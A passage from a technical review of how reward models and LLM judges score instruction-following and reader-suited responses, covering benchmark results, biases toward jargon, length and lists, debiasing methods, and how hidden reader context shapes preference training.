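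Many LLM judges made the same choice. GLM-4.6 scored −0.568 on the conflicting instructions, and its explanation in one case was that the user's latest and more specific request should come first. Of the 16 models with published results on this group, only Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5-mini scored above zero. A similar conflict could arise if a system prompt described all users as patients and one of them asked for the full clinical detail, and it is not obvious that the system prompt should take priority.

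### Violations that judges miss

Because responses satisfy about three-quarters of the constraints, a judge that marked every constraint as satisfied would usually be right. Wen and colleagues therefore measured separately how well judges detect violations. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of violations that a judge flags with the share of its flags that are correct.

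| Judge | F1 on satisfied constraints | F1 on violations |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 0.923 | 0.744 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.845 | 0.335 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct | 0.840 | 0.251 |

A judge that always said yes would score about 0.85 in the first column and 0 in the second. The two weakest judges also score close to 0.85 in the first column, so nearly all the useful information about them is in the second. Missed violations also distort rankings, because a judge that accepts a cold, clinical paragraph as reassuring gives it the same credit for tone as a paragraph that really would reassure a patient.

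Wen and colleagues then compared categories of constraint, using a measure that adjusts for the different numbers of satisfied and broken constraints in each. Judges did relatively well on Numerical and Format constraints but struggled with Style and Situation, where the gap between them and humans was also widest. The researchers suggest that judging these constraints requires an understanding of social context and that a yes-or-no verdict may not suit them.

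Ranking also became harder as the number of constraints rose, and in conversations of four or more turns. Responses from stronger language models were harder to rank, probably because they were better and more alike. But proprietary models such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote the responses for only 107 of the 842 instructions, while models with 8 or 9 billion parameters wrote them for 327. A judge used to train a leading model would therefore probably need to make harder distinctions than the average score reflects.

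### How far to trust the gap

The human score of 0.755 comes from people who had not labelled the data but followed the same procedure, with two annotators and an inspector who settled disagreements. Each LLM judge in the main comparison gave a single set of verdicts. Taking the majority of five verdicts on each constraint raised GLM-4.6's score from 0.422 to 0.484. The published gap is therefore probably wider than the gap between a model and one person working alone.

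The annotators' shared habits may widen the gap further. Half of the 22 had studied computer science, and all had passed the same training and examination. People who learned the same rules will tend to agree on whether a text is reassuring enough. A judge model might detect the same differences in tone and still lose marks because its threshold is different. Yes-or-no labels make this worse for matters of degree, so the gap is probably overstated more on Style and Situation than on word counts.

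Random errors in the labels have the opposite effect. They lower every judge's score, and a good judge's score the most, which makes differences between judges look smaller. The first two annotators agreed on 92 per cent of verdicts, but kappa was only 0.67, because they would often have agreed by chance when most constraints were satisfied. The paper also reports a kappa of 0.87 from a later check, but by then the annotators could see the earlier verdicts and the reasons for them. Neither figure is broken down by category, so the labels for tone may be less reliable than the labels overall.

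The choice of pairs matters most for dedicated reward models. Annotators removed 28.8 per cent of the candidate pairs, including those in which the responses differed greatly in style or writing quality for reasons unrelated to the constraints, and those in which the better-written response broke a constraint. As with RewardBench 2, the results therefore provide little evidence about cases where the better-written response breaks a constraint, and they may understate how often these models go wrong in use. But the annotators also removed some pairs that a reward model would probably have ranked correctly, because the better-written response obeyed more constraints. The finding about Style and Situation depends much less on this selection, because it comes from verdicts on single constraints.

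These problems make it uncertain how far Gemini-3-Pro is behind a careful human. They can't plausibly explain the difference between Gemini-3-Flash and Skywork's model on whole responses, since both ranked the same pairs against the same labels. Length can't explain it either, because the better response was longer in 49 per cent of pairs.

*IF-CRITIC* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2025), by largely the same research group, tested an almost identical Skywork model on four other labelled collections of response pairs. In each pair, one response satisfied every constraint and the other didn't, and the model chose correctly in 57 to 71 per cent of them. Skywork's result on IF-RewardBench is at the bottom of that range. A 14-billion-parameter judge that the group trained on verdicts about single constraints chose correctly in 88 to 98 per cent of the same pairs.

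### Picking the best of eight responses

To test whether the benchmark predicts performance in use, Wen and colleagues took 300 new instructions from an online chat service and had a language model write eight responses to each. Fifteen judges then picked the best response to each instruction, and annotators measured the share of constraints each response satisfied.

| Judge | Correlation on IF-RewardBench, whole responses | Constraints satisfied by its picks |
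|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.456 | 85.7% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.513 | 85.4% |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.270 | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.133 | 81.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 0.124 | 80.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.000 | 79.6% |

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed no ability to rank responses on the benchmark, so its 79.6 per cent is probably close to what random picks would achieve. Compared with that score, Skywork's model gained about two percentage points and GPT-5-mini about six. Even a good judge has limited room to improve on random picks when most of the eight responses already satisfy most constraints.

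IF-RewardBench ranked the 15 judges in much the same order as this experiment did. The published scores give a rank correlation of about 0.83 for whole responses, compared with about 0.61 for the checkable constraints in RewardBench 2. IF-RewardBench had an advantage because the same group defined success in the same way in both tests. Still, its wider range of constraints is closer to what people ask of a chatbot, which may well make it a better guide for developers.

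### Newer judges

The strongest judges in these tests date from late 2025, and such models have been improving quickly. In the same paper, Gemini-3-Flash scored 79 per cent on the checkable constraints in RewardBench 2, compared with 62 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025. Newer models may also have closed some of the gap on tone and situation.

Clearer instructions for the judge may not be enough to close the rest of the gap. *Agreement Without Alignment* (October 2026) tested a panel of five newer judges on three collections of texts that people had already labelled. Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote the scoring guidelines for clarity without seeing the human labels. The judges then agreed more with one another, but no more with the people. The collections didn't test instruction-following, and the judges started at their lowest reasoning settings, so the result may not carry over fully to IF-RewardBench.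 Still, it suggests that even when several LLM judges agree that a response sounds reassuring, a developer needs to check whether people think so too.

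## Jargon, length and lists when no reader is named

RewardBench 2 and IF-RewardBench test whether a reward model applies a requirement that the prompt states. Many prompts state none. "What are the health benefits of regular exercise?" leaves open who is asking and how technical the answer should be, so the score depends on the reward model's default preferences. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured these preferences for jargon, length, lists and vague claims, and compared them with people's choices. It also tested flattery, which has less to do with suiting a reader.

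### Rewriting a response twice

Average scores can't isolate the effect of jargon, because responses full of technical terms may also be longer or better informed. A fair test needs two responses that differ only in jargon. Asking a language model to add jargon to a response rarely produces such a pair, because the model usually changes other things too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) point out in *RATE* that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos when it rewrites a text, whatever the instruction.

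Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o answer each question, rewrite the answer with more jargon, and then rewrite the jargon version in plain language. They compared the two rewrites and left out the original, so that the effects of GPT-4o's other changes would cancel out. Suppose that jargon adds 0.2 to a response's score and GPT-4o's tidying adds 0.5. If the original scores 1.0, the jargon version scores 1.7, and comparing them would put the effect of jargon at 0.7. The second rewrite removes the jargon but keeps the tidying, so it scores 1.5, and comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of 0.2.

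In the paper's example, the plain sentence says that exercise helps maintain "healthy blood pressure and body weight". The jargon version uses "hemodynamic homeostasis" and "adipocyte lipolysis", the breakdown of fat in fat cells. For length, GPT-4o made the answer longer and then shorter. For vagueness, it wrote a broad overview without detail, then an answer of roughly the same length that covered one aspect in depth.

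Reber and colleagues proved that double rewriting gives the right answer on average if its side effects are equally likely in both directions and add the same amount to the score whether or not the feature is present. Typo correction probably meets the first condition, but length may not, because technical phrasing tends to take more words and simplifying removes them. The jargon sentence on exercise has 15 words and the plain one has 9. If the tested pairs resemble this one, part of the measured effect of jargon is an effect of length. In the paper's example of vagueness, the vague answer is a bulleted list and the specific one is prose, so a reward model that favours lists could score the vague answer higher because of its bullets.

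### What the models and the raters chose

Bharadwaj and colleagues collected human judgements on 100 pairs for each feature. The questions for jargon, length and lists came from Chatbot Arena, a site where the public compares chatbots. Three online workers in the United States or Britain judged each of these pairs, and the majority decided. The vagueness questions were about research on language processing, so three of the researchers judged those pairs. They knew what the study was testing, which makes the vagueness result weaker evidence.

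The four reward models had between 2 and 27 billion parameters and were all trained on the same 80,000 preference pairs, which Skywork released in 2024. The study measures skew and miscalibration. Skew is the share of pairs in which a model gives the higher score to the response with more of the feature. Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the model's choice differs from the raters' majority choice. A model can match the raters' skew and still be badly miscalibrated. If raters choose jargon in 20 pairs out of 100 and the model chooses it in 20 different pairs, both have a skew of 20 per cent, but miscalibration is 40 per cent.

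| Response with more... | Reward models chose it | People chose it | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | Over 50% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | Below 44% |
| List structure | 89.5% | 89.5% | About 15% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | – | Over 50% |

The limit for length follows from the published average across all five features. The dash marks a value that the paper shows only in a chart.

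The reward models chose the jargon version in 47.5 per cent of pairs, so they didn't favour jargon, but they lacked people's clear preference for plain language. A model that chose jargon at that rate, regardless of what people chose, would disagree with the raters on about 49 per cent of pairs. The reward models disagreed slightly more often than that, so their choices gave no useful indication of which jargon answers people would accept.

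Some of that disagreement comes from the raters. The published agreement rates imply that all three raters made the same choice on only about 32 per cent of jargon pairs and 16 per cent of length pairs, compared with 25 per cent if they had chosen at random. If each rater favoured plain language 70 per cent of the time regardless of the pair, the jargon votes would look much the same. A second panel of such raters would disagree with the first on about a third of pairs, so even an excellent model could not get close to zero miscalibration. The difference in skew is firmer evidence because it doesn't depend on the verdict for any particular pair.

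Three LLM judges, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also disagreed with the raters, most of all on length and vagueness. The judges' instructions were only to choose the better response.

The result for length may not hold for later reward models, because *One Bias After Another* reports that several newer ones overcorrect. Its test used school mathematics problems, with correct answers of about 171 words and wordier versions of about 477. Making the correct answer wordier led an older model to pick it over a wrong one more often, but led several newer models to pick it less often.

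### From a small imbalance to a strong habit

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the cause in 2,500 of the Skywork training pairs. When only one response in a pair had jargon, it was chosen 54.4 per cent of the time, compared with 65.5 per cent when only one was a list. They suggest that reward models turn modest imbalances like these into much stronger preferences.

The Bradley-Terry formula shows how that could happen without any mistake in training. If nothing else distinguished the responses, the best-fitting score gap would be about 0.18 for jargon and 0.64 for lists. Even with a gap of 0.18, the jargon version would score higher every time two responses were otherwise identical, so skew would be 100 per cent. If a language model had used jargon and plain wording equally often, then after reinforcement learning with β at 0.1 it would use jargon about six times as often as plain wording.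 If it had used lists and prose equally often, it would use lists about 600 times as often as prose.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) show in *From Lists to Emojis* that very few preference pairs can teach a reward model to favour lists. They removed every response containing a list from a preference dataset and trained a reward model on the remaining 71,600 pairs. Given two responses that differed only in list formatting, the model chose the list 51 per cent of the time. Adding about 100 pairs in which the list always won raised this to 71.5 per cent, and adding about 500 raised it to 77.5 per cent. However, lists never lost in this training data, whereas in Skywork's data they lost about a third of the time and jargon lost nearly half the time.

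The Skywork figures only partly fit the explanation. Lists rose from 65.5 per cent in the training pairs to a skew of 89.5 per cent, as expected from amplification, but people chose them equally often in the test. Jargon fell from 54.4 per cent to 47.5 per cent, whereas amplification would have raised it.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also correlated each feature with the choices made by test raters and by a reward model. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was −0.12 for the raters and +0.36 for the model. This confirms that the model relied on features that people mildly disliked, but it doesn't show that the training labels were responsible, because the −0.12 comes from the test raters. Length is the clearest counterexample to that explanation. Its correlation was +0.67 with the model's choices and −0.09 with the raters'. The correlation in the training sample was close to the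 raters' figure, so those labels apparently contained no preference for length that the model could have amplified.

Part of a reward model's preference for formatting may come from the language model it is built on. When Zhang and colleagues removed every response with bold text from the training data, the reward model still scored bold text higher 57.5 per cent of the time.

Another part may come from how reward models learn exceptions. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained a reward model with 1 billion parameters 25 times, each time leaving out some of the users who had supplied the preferences. This let them compare how well the model ranked the same pair with and without having trained on it. On new pairs, the model relied heavily on length and complexity. When the shorter or simpler response was better, the model ranked the pair correctly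 mainly if it had trained on it, which suggests that it had memorised the exceptions. A reward model trained this way could learn that one patient preferred a simple answer without learning that patients often do. The analysis finds associations, not causes. A smaller run with a larger model gave similar results.

### Training pairs that count against jargon

Bharadwaj and colleagues used counterfactual data augmentation to correct these preferences. This method adds altered copies of existing examples to the training data. For jargon, they found training pairs in which neither response was technical and had GPT-4o add jargon to the rejected one, leaving the chosen response and the preference label unchanged. They then trained the reward models further on 750 such pairs and 250 ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena.

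Average miscalibration across the five features fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent. The average gap between the models' skew and people's skew fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, barely changed. The next table gives the changes in percentage points for the four features discussed here.

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration |
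|---|---|---|---|
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| List structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |

Miscalibration improved by more than chance can easily explain only for jargon and vagueness. Lists had little miscalibration to correct, and the extra training moved the models away from people's preferences. Training against jargon, length and vagueness together reduced the jargon skew from 47.5 to just over 23 per cent, almost as well as training against jargon alone.

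After training on pairs that targeted jargon, the models chose the version with jargon less often, in about 22 per cent of pairs, almost the same as people's 20.9 per cent. But their miscalibration, the share of pairs on which they disagreed with people, was still above 33 per cent, roughly what we would expect if their choices were unrelated to people's. There is therefore little sign that the models had learned when people want jargon. A rule that always chose the plain version would have done better, disagreeing with people on only 20.9 per cent of pairs.

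### Repairs that don't penalise a feature directly

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, June 2026) gives less weight to training pairs whose ranking seems to depend on presentation. Before training, simple rules produce altered copies of each chosen response, for example by removing bullets and headings, cutting repetition or toning down confident phrases. During training, the reward model scores these copies as well as the original. Suppose the chosen response beats the rejected one by 0.8 points with its bullets and by 0.3 without them. The lead has changed by 0.5, so the pair gets half its normal weight. If removing the bullets makes the chosen response lose, the weight falls further, though never below a tenth.

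Liu and colleagues trained reward models on Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B and tested them on RM-Bench, which includes a hard set where the worse response is presented more elaborately. Accuracy on this set rose from 41.3 to 50.0 per cent for the 4B model and from 49.8 to 54.4 per cent for the 8B model. Presentation no longer pulled the 4B model's accuracy below the 50 per cent expected from random choice, but the model still couldn't reliably identify the better response. On RewardBench 2 overall, the 4B model gained 2.6 points and the 8B model 0.1.

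Computing the weights once, before training, lowered the hard-set score to 38.5 per cent, because a reward model's biases must form before anyone can tell which pairs encourage them. Liu and colleagues also found that using the altered copies as additional training pairs gave worse results than using them only to set weights. This is consistent with the earlier repair, because their copies removed surface features from chosen responses, whereas Bharadwaj and colleagues added an unwanted feature to rejected ones.

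DynaCF has no rule for jargon. A simple rule can delete bullets without changing the content, but it can't replace "adipocyte lipolysis" with plainer words, because that requires knowing what the term means. The method also treats presentation as irrelevant even when the user requests a format. If a user asked for a list and the response with a list was preferred for that reason, removing its bullets should change the score, but DynaCF would give that pair of responses less weight.

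*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, October 2025) presents a method that discourages any correlation between a reward model's scores and features such as length and tone. The method brought these correlations close to zero on RM-Bench, where the resulting model averaged 71.0 per cent, against 70.1 for the best of the models it was compared with. However, a correlation of zero across all prompts could mean either that a model ignores length or that it rewards long answers for specialists and short ones for patients.

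Retraining a reward model to remove some biases can also strengthen another. Zhang and colleagues tested a reward model before and after other researchers had retrained it to remove several biases, but not formatting bias. Its preference for lists rose from 68.5 to 84 per cent.

### Jargon for whom?

None of the repairs gives a reward model information about who will read the response. Bharadwaj and colleagues define jargon as a fault when it is unnecessary, but whether "hemodynamic" is necessary depends on the reader. Their raters were fluent English speakers giving their own preferences, and a panel of cardiologists might have chosen the technical version far more often. The raters also did not take a comprehension test.

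GPT-4o was told to write the jargon version for "a technically proficient audience" and the plain version for "a non-expert audience". Neither the raters nor the reward models saw these descriptions. The test therefore counts one answer in each pair as better without specifying the intended reader.

Training on the counterfactual pairs builds the same assumption into the repaired model, because the added jargon is always in the rejected response. GPT-4o labelled each question as technical or non-technical, but the rule for selecting pairs doesn't use that label. Training may therefore lower the score of the physician's answer about high blood pressure even when the prompt says a physician will read it. The study doesn't test this, and an unchanged RewardBench average can't rule it out. The risk is greater if a reward model makes little use of the prompt, as Cai and colleagues found with their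 small models.

A developer could look for this problem in the preference data before training. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes a method that groups the data by topic and measures which features the labels favour within each group. This method could show whether a preference against jargon applies only to everyday questions or also to technical ones.

Yuan and colleagues taught language models to follow word limits by reversing the preferred response when the limit changed, and a developer could also do this with the jargon rewrites. The developer could add "for a non-expert" to the prompt and mark the plain version as chosen, then replace those words with "for a specialist" and swap the labels. Jargon would then be preferred as often as it is rejected, so a reward model could rank the pairs correctly only by using the stated reader.

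## Reversing the preference by changing the reader

Swapping the labels whenever the stated reader changes can work only if a reward model trained on pairs can represent the swap, and in principle it can. For example, the prompts "Explain high blood pressure to a child" and "Explain high blood pressure to a physician" could have the same two answers, one plain and one technical. The scores in this table fit both preferences.

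| Prompt | Plain answer | Technical answer | Technical minus plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| For a child | 1.5 | −1.5 | −3.0 |
| For a physician | −1.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |

The Bradley-Terry formula lets the model rank the same answers differently for each prompt. With a gap of 3 points, the loss is only 0.05 per pair.

To reverse its preference when the reader changes, the model needs a term in its score that depends on prompt and answer jointly. If it only added one number for the prompt to another for the answer, the prompt's number would be the same for both answers and cancel out of the gap between their scores, so the same answer would win for every reader. The simplest joint term is a product. If expertise is +1 for the physician and −1 for the child, and technicality is +1 for the technical answer and −1 for the plain one, then 1.5 × expertise × technicality gives exactly the scores in the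 table. Large neural networks can learn products like this, but whether a particular reward model does so depends on its training data.

### How the mix of readers affects training

Suppose that 90 per cent of the training prompts name a physician, so the technical answer wins in 90 per cent of pairs. A model that ignores the reader can give the technical answer a fixed lead and be right 90 per cent of the time. The best fixed lead is log(0.9 / 0.1), or about 2.2 points, and the average loss is then

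−0.9 × log 0.9 − 0.1 × log 0.1 ≈ 0.33 nats

If children and physicians are equally common, the best fixed lead is zero. The model is then right half the time, and its loss is log 2, or about 0.69 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural).

| Technical answer wins in | Accuracy without using the reader | Loss without using the reader | Loss with a 3-point gap for each reader |
|---|---|---|---|
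| 90% of pairs | 90% | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| 50% of pairs | 50% | 0.69 | 0.05 |

Learning to use the reader therefore lowers the loss by 0.28 nats per pair in the lopsided data and by 0.64 in the balanced data. The lopsided data still push the model somewhat towards using the reader, because the loss is 2.30 nats on each child's pair and only 0.11 on each physician's pair. With enough of these pairs, the model may well learn the rule. But it could also reduce the loss by memorising the exceptions, as the small reward model that Verhoeven and colleagues studied apparently did with simpler responses. A test set with the same mix of readers wouldn't expose the problem, because a model that ignored the reader would still score 90 per cent, compared with 50 per cent on a balanced test set.

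### When nobody states the reader

Many prompts don't name a reader. The child's request and the physician's request are then the same text, so the model has to rank the responses in the same order for both. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term hidden context for missing information like this, which affects the rater's choice but isn't part of the model's input. They proved that Bradley-Terry training then ranks responses by their Borda count, provided that every pair of responses is equally common in the data and the data are unlimited. A response's Borda count is its average chance of beating the alternatives.

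Suppose 60 physicians and 40 patients compare three answers to "What is high blood pressure?": a technical answer, a plain one, and a rambling version of the plain one. From best to worst, the physicians rank them technical, plain, rambling, while the patients rank them plain, rambling, technical.

| Answer | Beats technical | Beats plain | Beats rambling | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
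| Plain | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Rambling | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The plain answer has the highest average, so training gives it the highest score, even though 60 per cent of raters prefer the technical one. The best-fitting scores put the plain answer about 0.3 points ahead, which predicts that 58 per cent of raters would choose it over the technical answer, but only 40 per cent do. Without the rambling answer in the data, the technical answer would lead by 0.4 points. Adding the rambling answer, which is nobody's first choice, therefore reverses the order of the other two, and collecting more ratings wouldn't change this.

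Raters who understood the rule could exploit it. If the physicians claimed to prefer the rambling answer to the plain one, the plain answer's average would drop to 40 per cent and the technical answer would rank first.

In this example the Borda rule favours the minority, but it can also work against them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for students applying to university. Most of the students are well off and would rather not read about a grant for poorer students. Suppose the 80 per cent of users who are well off lose 1 point of usefulness from the information, while the other 20 per cent gain 20 points. The information is worth 3.2 points on average, yet raters prefer the answer without it in 80 per cent of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. A comparison records which answer a rater prefers but not how much the difference matters. Siththaranjan and colleagues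 proved that for every method that learns only from such comparisons, there is some population for which it ranks answers wrongly by average usefulness.

They also found that the learned order does match average usefulness if the hidden differences add the same kind of random variation to every response. Differences in expertise don't meet this condition, because expertise makes the technical answer more useful and the plain one less useful.

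A hidden mix of readers can also favour compromises. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) show in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that direct preference optimisation (DPO) follows the Borda rule too. In one example, three equally common types of reader value summaries as follows.

| Reader | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants detail | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Wants brevity | 4 | 1 | 0 |
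| Mildly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average value but the highest Borda count. It beats each of the others in only about 50.3 per cent of comparisons, but best-of-N would still choose it every time, and two of the three types of reader would get a summary they value at 1 instead of 4. In another example from the same paper, raising a third response's share of the data from 2 to 4 per cent swaps the order of the other two.

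Developers can do better if they know something about the raters. Shirali and colleagues derive an approximate correction to DPO that needs only a second comparison from the same rater for each item. A method guaranteed to find the best average answer needs a label from every type of reader on every pair, and can use only the pairs on which all types agree. They conclude that developers would have to train a separate reward model for each type to use all the data. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) argues for having raters compare three responses instead of two.

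Siththaranjan and colleagues instead train a reward model to output a range of scores for each response. Developers can tell from a wide range that raters disagree for reasons the prompt doesn't reveal, but not which answer the current reader needs. Naming the reader in the prompt could show that.

### A dataset made of reversals

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models use such information, in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*. They divide the task into inferring the context (who is asking and why) and judging the responses within it. If the prompt has one true context, the error in a model's score gap is at most the sum of two parts:

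|true gap − model's gap| ≤ |true gap − model's gap given the true context| + |model's gap given the true context − model's gap given the inferred context|

Suppose a patient asks about high blood pressure, and the plain answer should score 2 points higher than the technical one. The model would score it 1.5 points higher if told that the reader is a patient. Instead, it wrongly infers that the reader is a physician and scores the technical answer 1 point higher. The total error is 3 points, of which 0.5 comes from misjudging the answers for a patient and 2.5 from inferring the wrong reader. The wrong inference would do little harm if one answer were clearly better for both readers.

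The researchers built a dataset that states the context, so it can measure how well a model judges responses separately from how well it guesses the context. The dataset contains more than 20,000 samples, and each context is paired with another that reverses the preference between the same two responses. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the contexts and responses for prompts from an existing collection, then rejected samples that failed a list of requirements, including that both responses be good and that each be clearly better in its own context. About 42,000 starting prompts yielded 10,167 pairs of samples for training and 1,000 for testing.

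One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One response covers nutrition and history, and the other covers sales and supply chains. The context comes in two forms. A criterion states directly what matters, such as the economic impact. A scenario implies the criterion by describing the situation, such as a student writing for a nutrition class or another preparing for a business studies competition.

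The table shows how often some of the models chose the right response, in per cent.

| Judge | No context | Criterion | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM (13B), dedicated reward model | 52.3 | 87.6 | 77.3 |
| Mistral RM (7B), dedicated reward model | 51.0 | 86.7 | 74.9 |
| Mistral RM after training on reversals | 51.1 | 98.5 | 96.2 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct, LLM judge | 51.6 | 92.5 | 81.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, LLM judge | 50.2 | 90.1 | 74.8 |
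| Humans, 100 samples per form | – | 97.0 | 95.0 |

Without a context, every model scored close to 50 per cent, as expected from the design. With one, even the ordinary reward models scored far above chance, so they had learned from ordinary preference data to use some information about the situation. Every model did worse with scenarios than with criteria, because it had to infer what mattered. Training on reversals almost eliminated that difference. A 2-billion-parameter model built on Gemma also improved with this training, from 65.5 to 90.9 per cent on scenarios.

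The 96 per cent figure doesn't show that the trained model judges better than people. The human judges were the researchers, and with 100 scenarios their true rate could be between 91 and 99 per cent. The model had also been trained on samples from the same generator. GPT-4 Turbo probably scored low on material it wrote because it gave each response a rating and the researchers broke ties at random.

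### What the reversals added

A comparison within the same paper separates the effect of reversals from the effect of simply including a context. Pitis and colleagues also trained Mistral RM on 40,000 samples from an older collection in which every pair comes with a criterion, but the criterion seldom decides the outcome. On the matching test set, Mistral RM without this training was right 89.4 per cent of the time without the criterion and 91.5 per cent with it. This is close to the lopsided case in which a model gets 90 per cent without using information about the reader.

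The researchers then tested both versions on Multifaceted Bench, another group's dataset that neither had trained on, in which a system prompt determines which of two responses is better. The original Mistral RM scored 67.9 per cent. The version trained on the older collection scored 64.1, and the version trained on reversals (along with some ordinary pairs) scored 78.7. Stating a criterion in the training data apparently helps little unless a model that ignores it gets pairs wrong.

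For each pair of samples, the researchers picked one criterion and one scenario at random, so the reversal training didn't show the model both sides of each pair in the same form. The important condition seems to be that, across the whole dataset, the response alone doesn't help predict the label.

Pitis and colleagues also tested an instruction that should be hard for a reward model to overlook. They took 1,000 ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena and told the model to look for bad examples and give poor responses higher ratings. UltraRM still agreed with the users' preference in 72 per cent of pairs, compared with 77 per cent without the instruction. If it had reversed all its usual choices, it would have agreed in 23 per cent. Agreement fell to 39 per cent for GPT-4 Turbo and 35 per cent for Llama 3 70B Instruct.

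The model trained on reversals agreed in 52 per cent of pairs, so it neither kept its usual preference nor reversed it. This may be because both responses in the reversal data are good, so the model never had to prefer a bad one in training. It learned to choose between good responses with different strengths, which is closer to what suiting a reader requires.

Real users' preferences are harder to predict because nobody records their criteria. GPT-4 tried to guess a criterion for each of the same Chatbot Arena pairs from the prompt and the two responses, but its guesses raised the trained model's agreement with users only from 77.2 to 78.1 per cent. When GPT-4 also saw which response the user had chosen, agreement rose to 90.9 per cent. Some of that increase must come from criteria that revealed the user's choice. Still, the results suggest that the model was limited more by not knowing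 what users wanted than by its ability to judge the responses.

The dataset leaves out the most important reversal for readers, between a plain answer for a child and a technical answer for a physician. GPT-4 Turbo's instructions ruled out criteria such as "simplicity" and "level of detail", as well as pairs of direct opposites, and this reversal would probably have broken both rules. The researchers also chose samples that are easy to judge once the context is known. A score of 96 per cent shows that pairwise training can teach a model to apply a stated context, but real requests with subtler differences would be harder.

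### Newer models and principles written by people

Later work gives mixed evidence on whether these gains carry over. *RewardAnything*, by Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), tested how well models follow written principles. The researchers compiled 200 principles, one of which favours "clear, concise language without any jargons". They used 50 in a benchmark called RABench and kept the other 150 for training. Ten language models wrote responses to each combination of prompt and principle, and four LLM judges ranked them. The researchers kept only the rankings that enough judges agreed on and that two human annotators both accepted, which left 1,002 rankings, or about 31,800 pairs.

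| Judge | Pairs in the right order | Style principles only |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, dedicated | 63.0% | 64.5% |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B, dedicated | 64.8% | 66.9% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, dedicated | 71.4% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, LLM judge | 71.3% | 70.7% |
| RewardAnything-8B, trained from Qwen3-8B | 81.9% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4.1, LLM judge | 82.5% | 82.2% |

The dedicated reward models scored well above chance, but this doesn't prove that they used the principle. RABench doesn't balance its pairs by reversing them. Every response was an attempt to follow the principle, and the more capable language models probably wrote better responses in general, so a model could score fairly well by rewarding general quality. GPT-4.1 also had an advantage because it was one of the four judges whose verdicts became the answer key.

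RewardAnything's improvement over Qwen3-8B is better evidence, because the two models share the same starting weights and none of the test principles appeared in training. When the researchers removed the principles from both training and testing, accuracy fell to 67.4 per cent, below that of the untrained model. Unlike a dedicated reward model, RewardAnything reasons in writing before it scores and ranks the whole list of responses. Without the written reasoning, its accuracy was 73.9 per cent.

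Yu and colleagues also converted the training rankings into pairs, which lowered accuracy to 73.2 per cent. That is slightly better than the untrained model, so training on pairs did improve how well the model followed principles, but far less than training on full rankings. The difference may be partly because the test itself asks for rankings. Pitis and colleagues obtained a much larger gain from pairs, though on a dataset in which the context alone determines the preferred response in each pair.

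Principles written by people are some improvement on contexts generated by GPT-4 Turbo. But a principle, like a criterion, specifies directly what to reward, whereas a description such as "I left school at 14 and have just started blood pressure tablets" requires the model to infer what text the person needs. User profiles are closer to such descriptions. In *EVALUESTEER* (2025), reward models did better with a profile than without one, but stayed over 25 per cent below the benchmark's "oracle" level.

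### Learning the reader from past choices

Some systems show the reward model a user's earlier choices instead of a description of the user. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether the predictions of reward models trained to use such examples depend on which response the user chose. They swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in the examples and left the text unchanged. A user who had always picked plain answers would now appear to have always picked technical ones, so many predictions should have flipped. On average, 85.95 per cent of the originally correct predictions stayed the same.

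The models did make some use of the examples. On one dataset, including them raised a Qwen model's accuracy on its training data from 48 to 97 per cent. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model relied on shortcuts in the text, such as a user's earlier questions. A user who asks about drug interactions may well be a physician, and a model can use that clue without learning anything from the user's choices.

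The remedy writes each past choice directly into a small part of the model's weights. The update moves the model's internal output for the chosen response in the direction associated with higher scores, and its output for the rejected response in the opposite direction. Swapping the labels reverses the update, so the two cases can't have the same effect on the model. The remedy improved accuracy by up to 5.85 percentage points over earlier methods.

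Another option is to turn the choices into a written description. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo label their test set from the viewpoint of five invented users, then tested how well the reward model trained on reversals predicted those labels.

| Information about the user | Agreement with the labels |
|---|---|
| None | 52.8% |
| Profile inferred from 2 choices | 63.7% |
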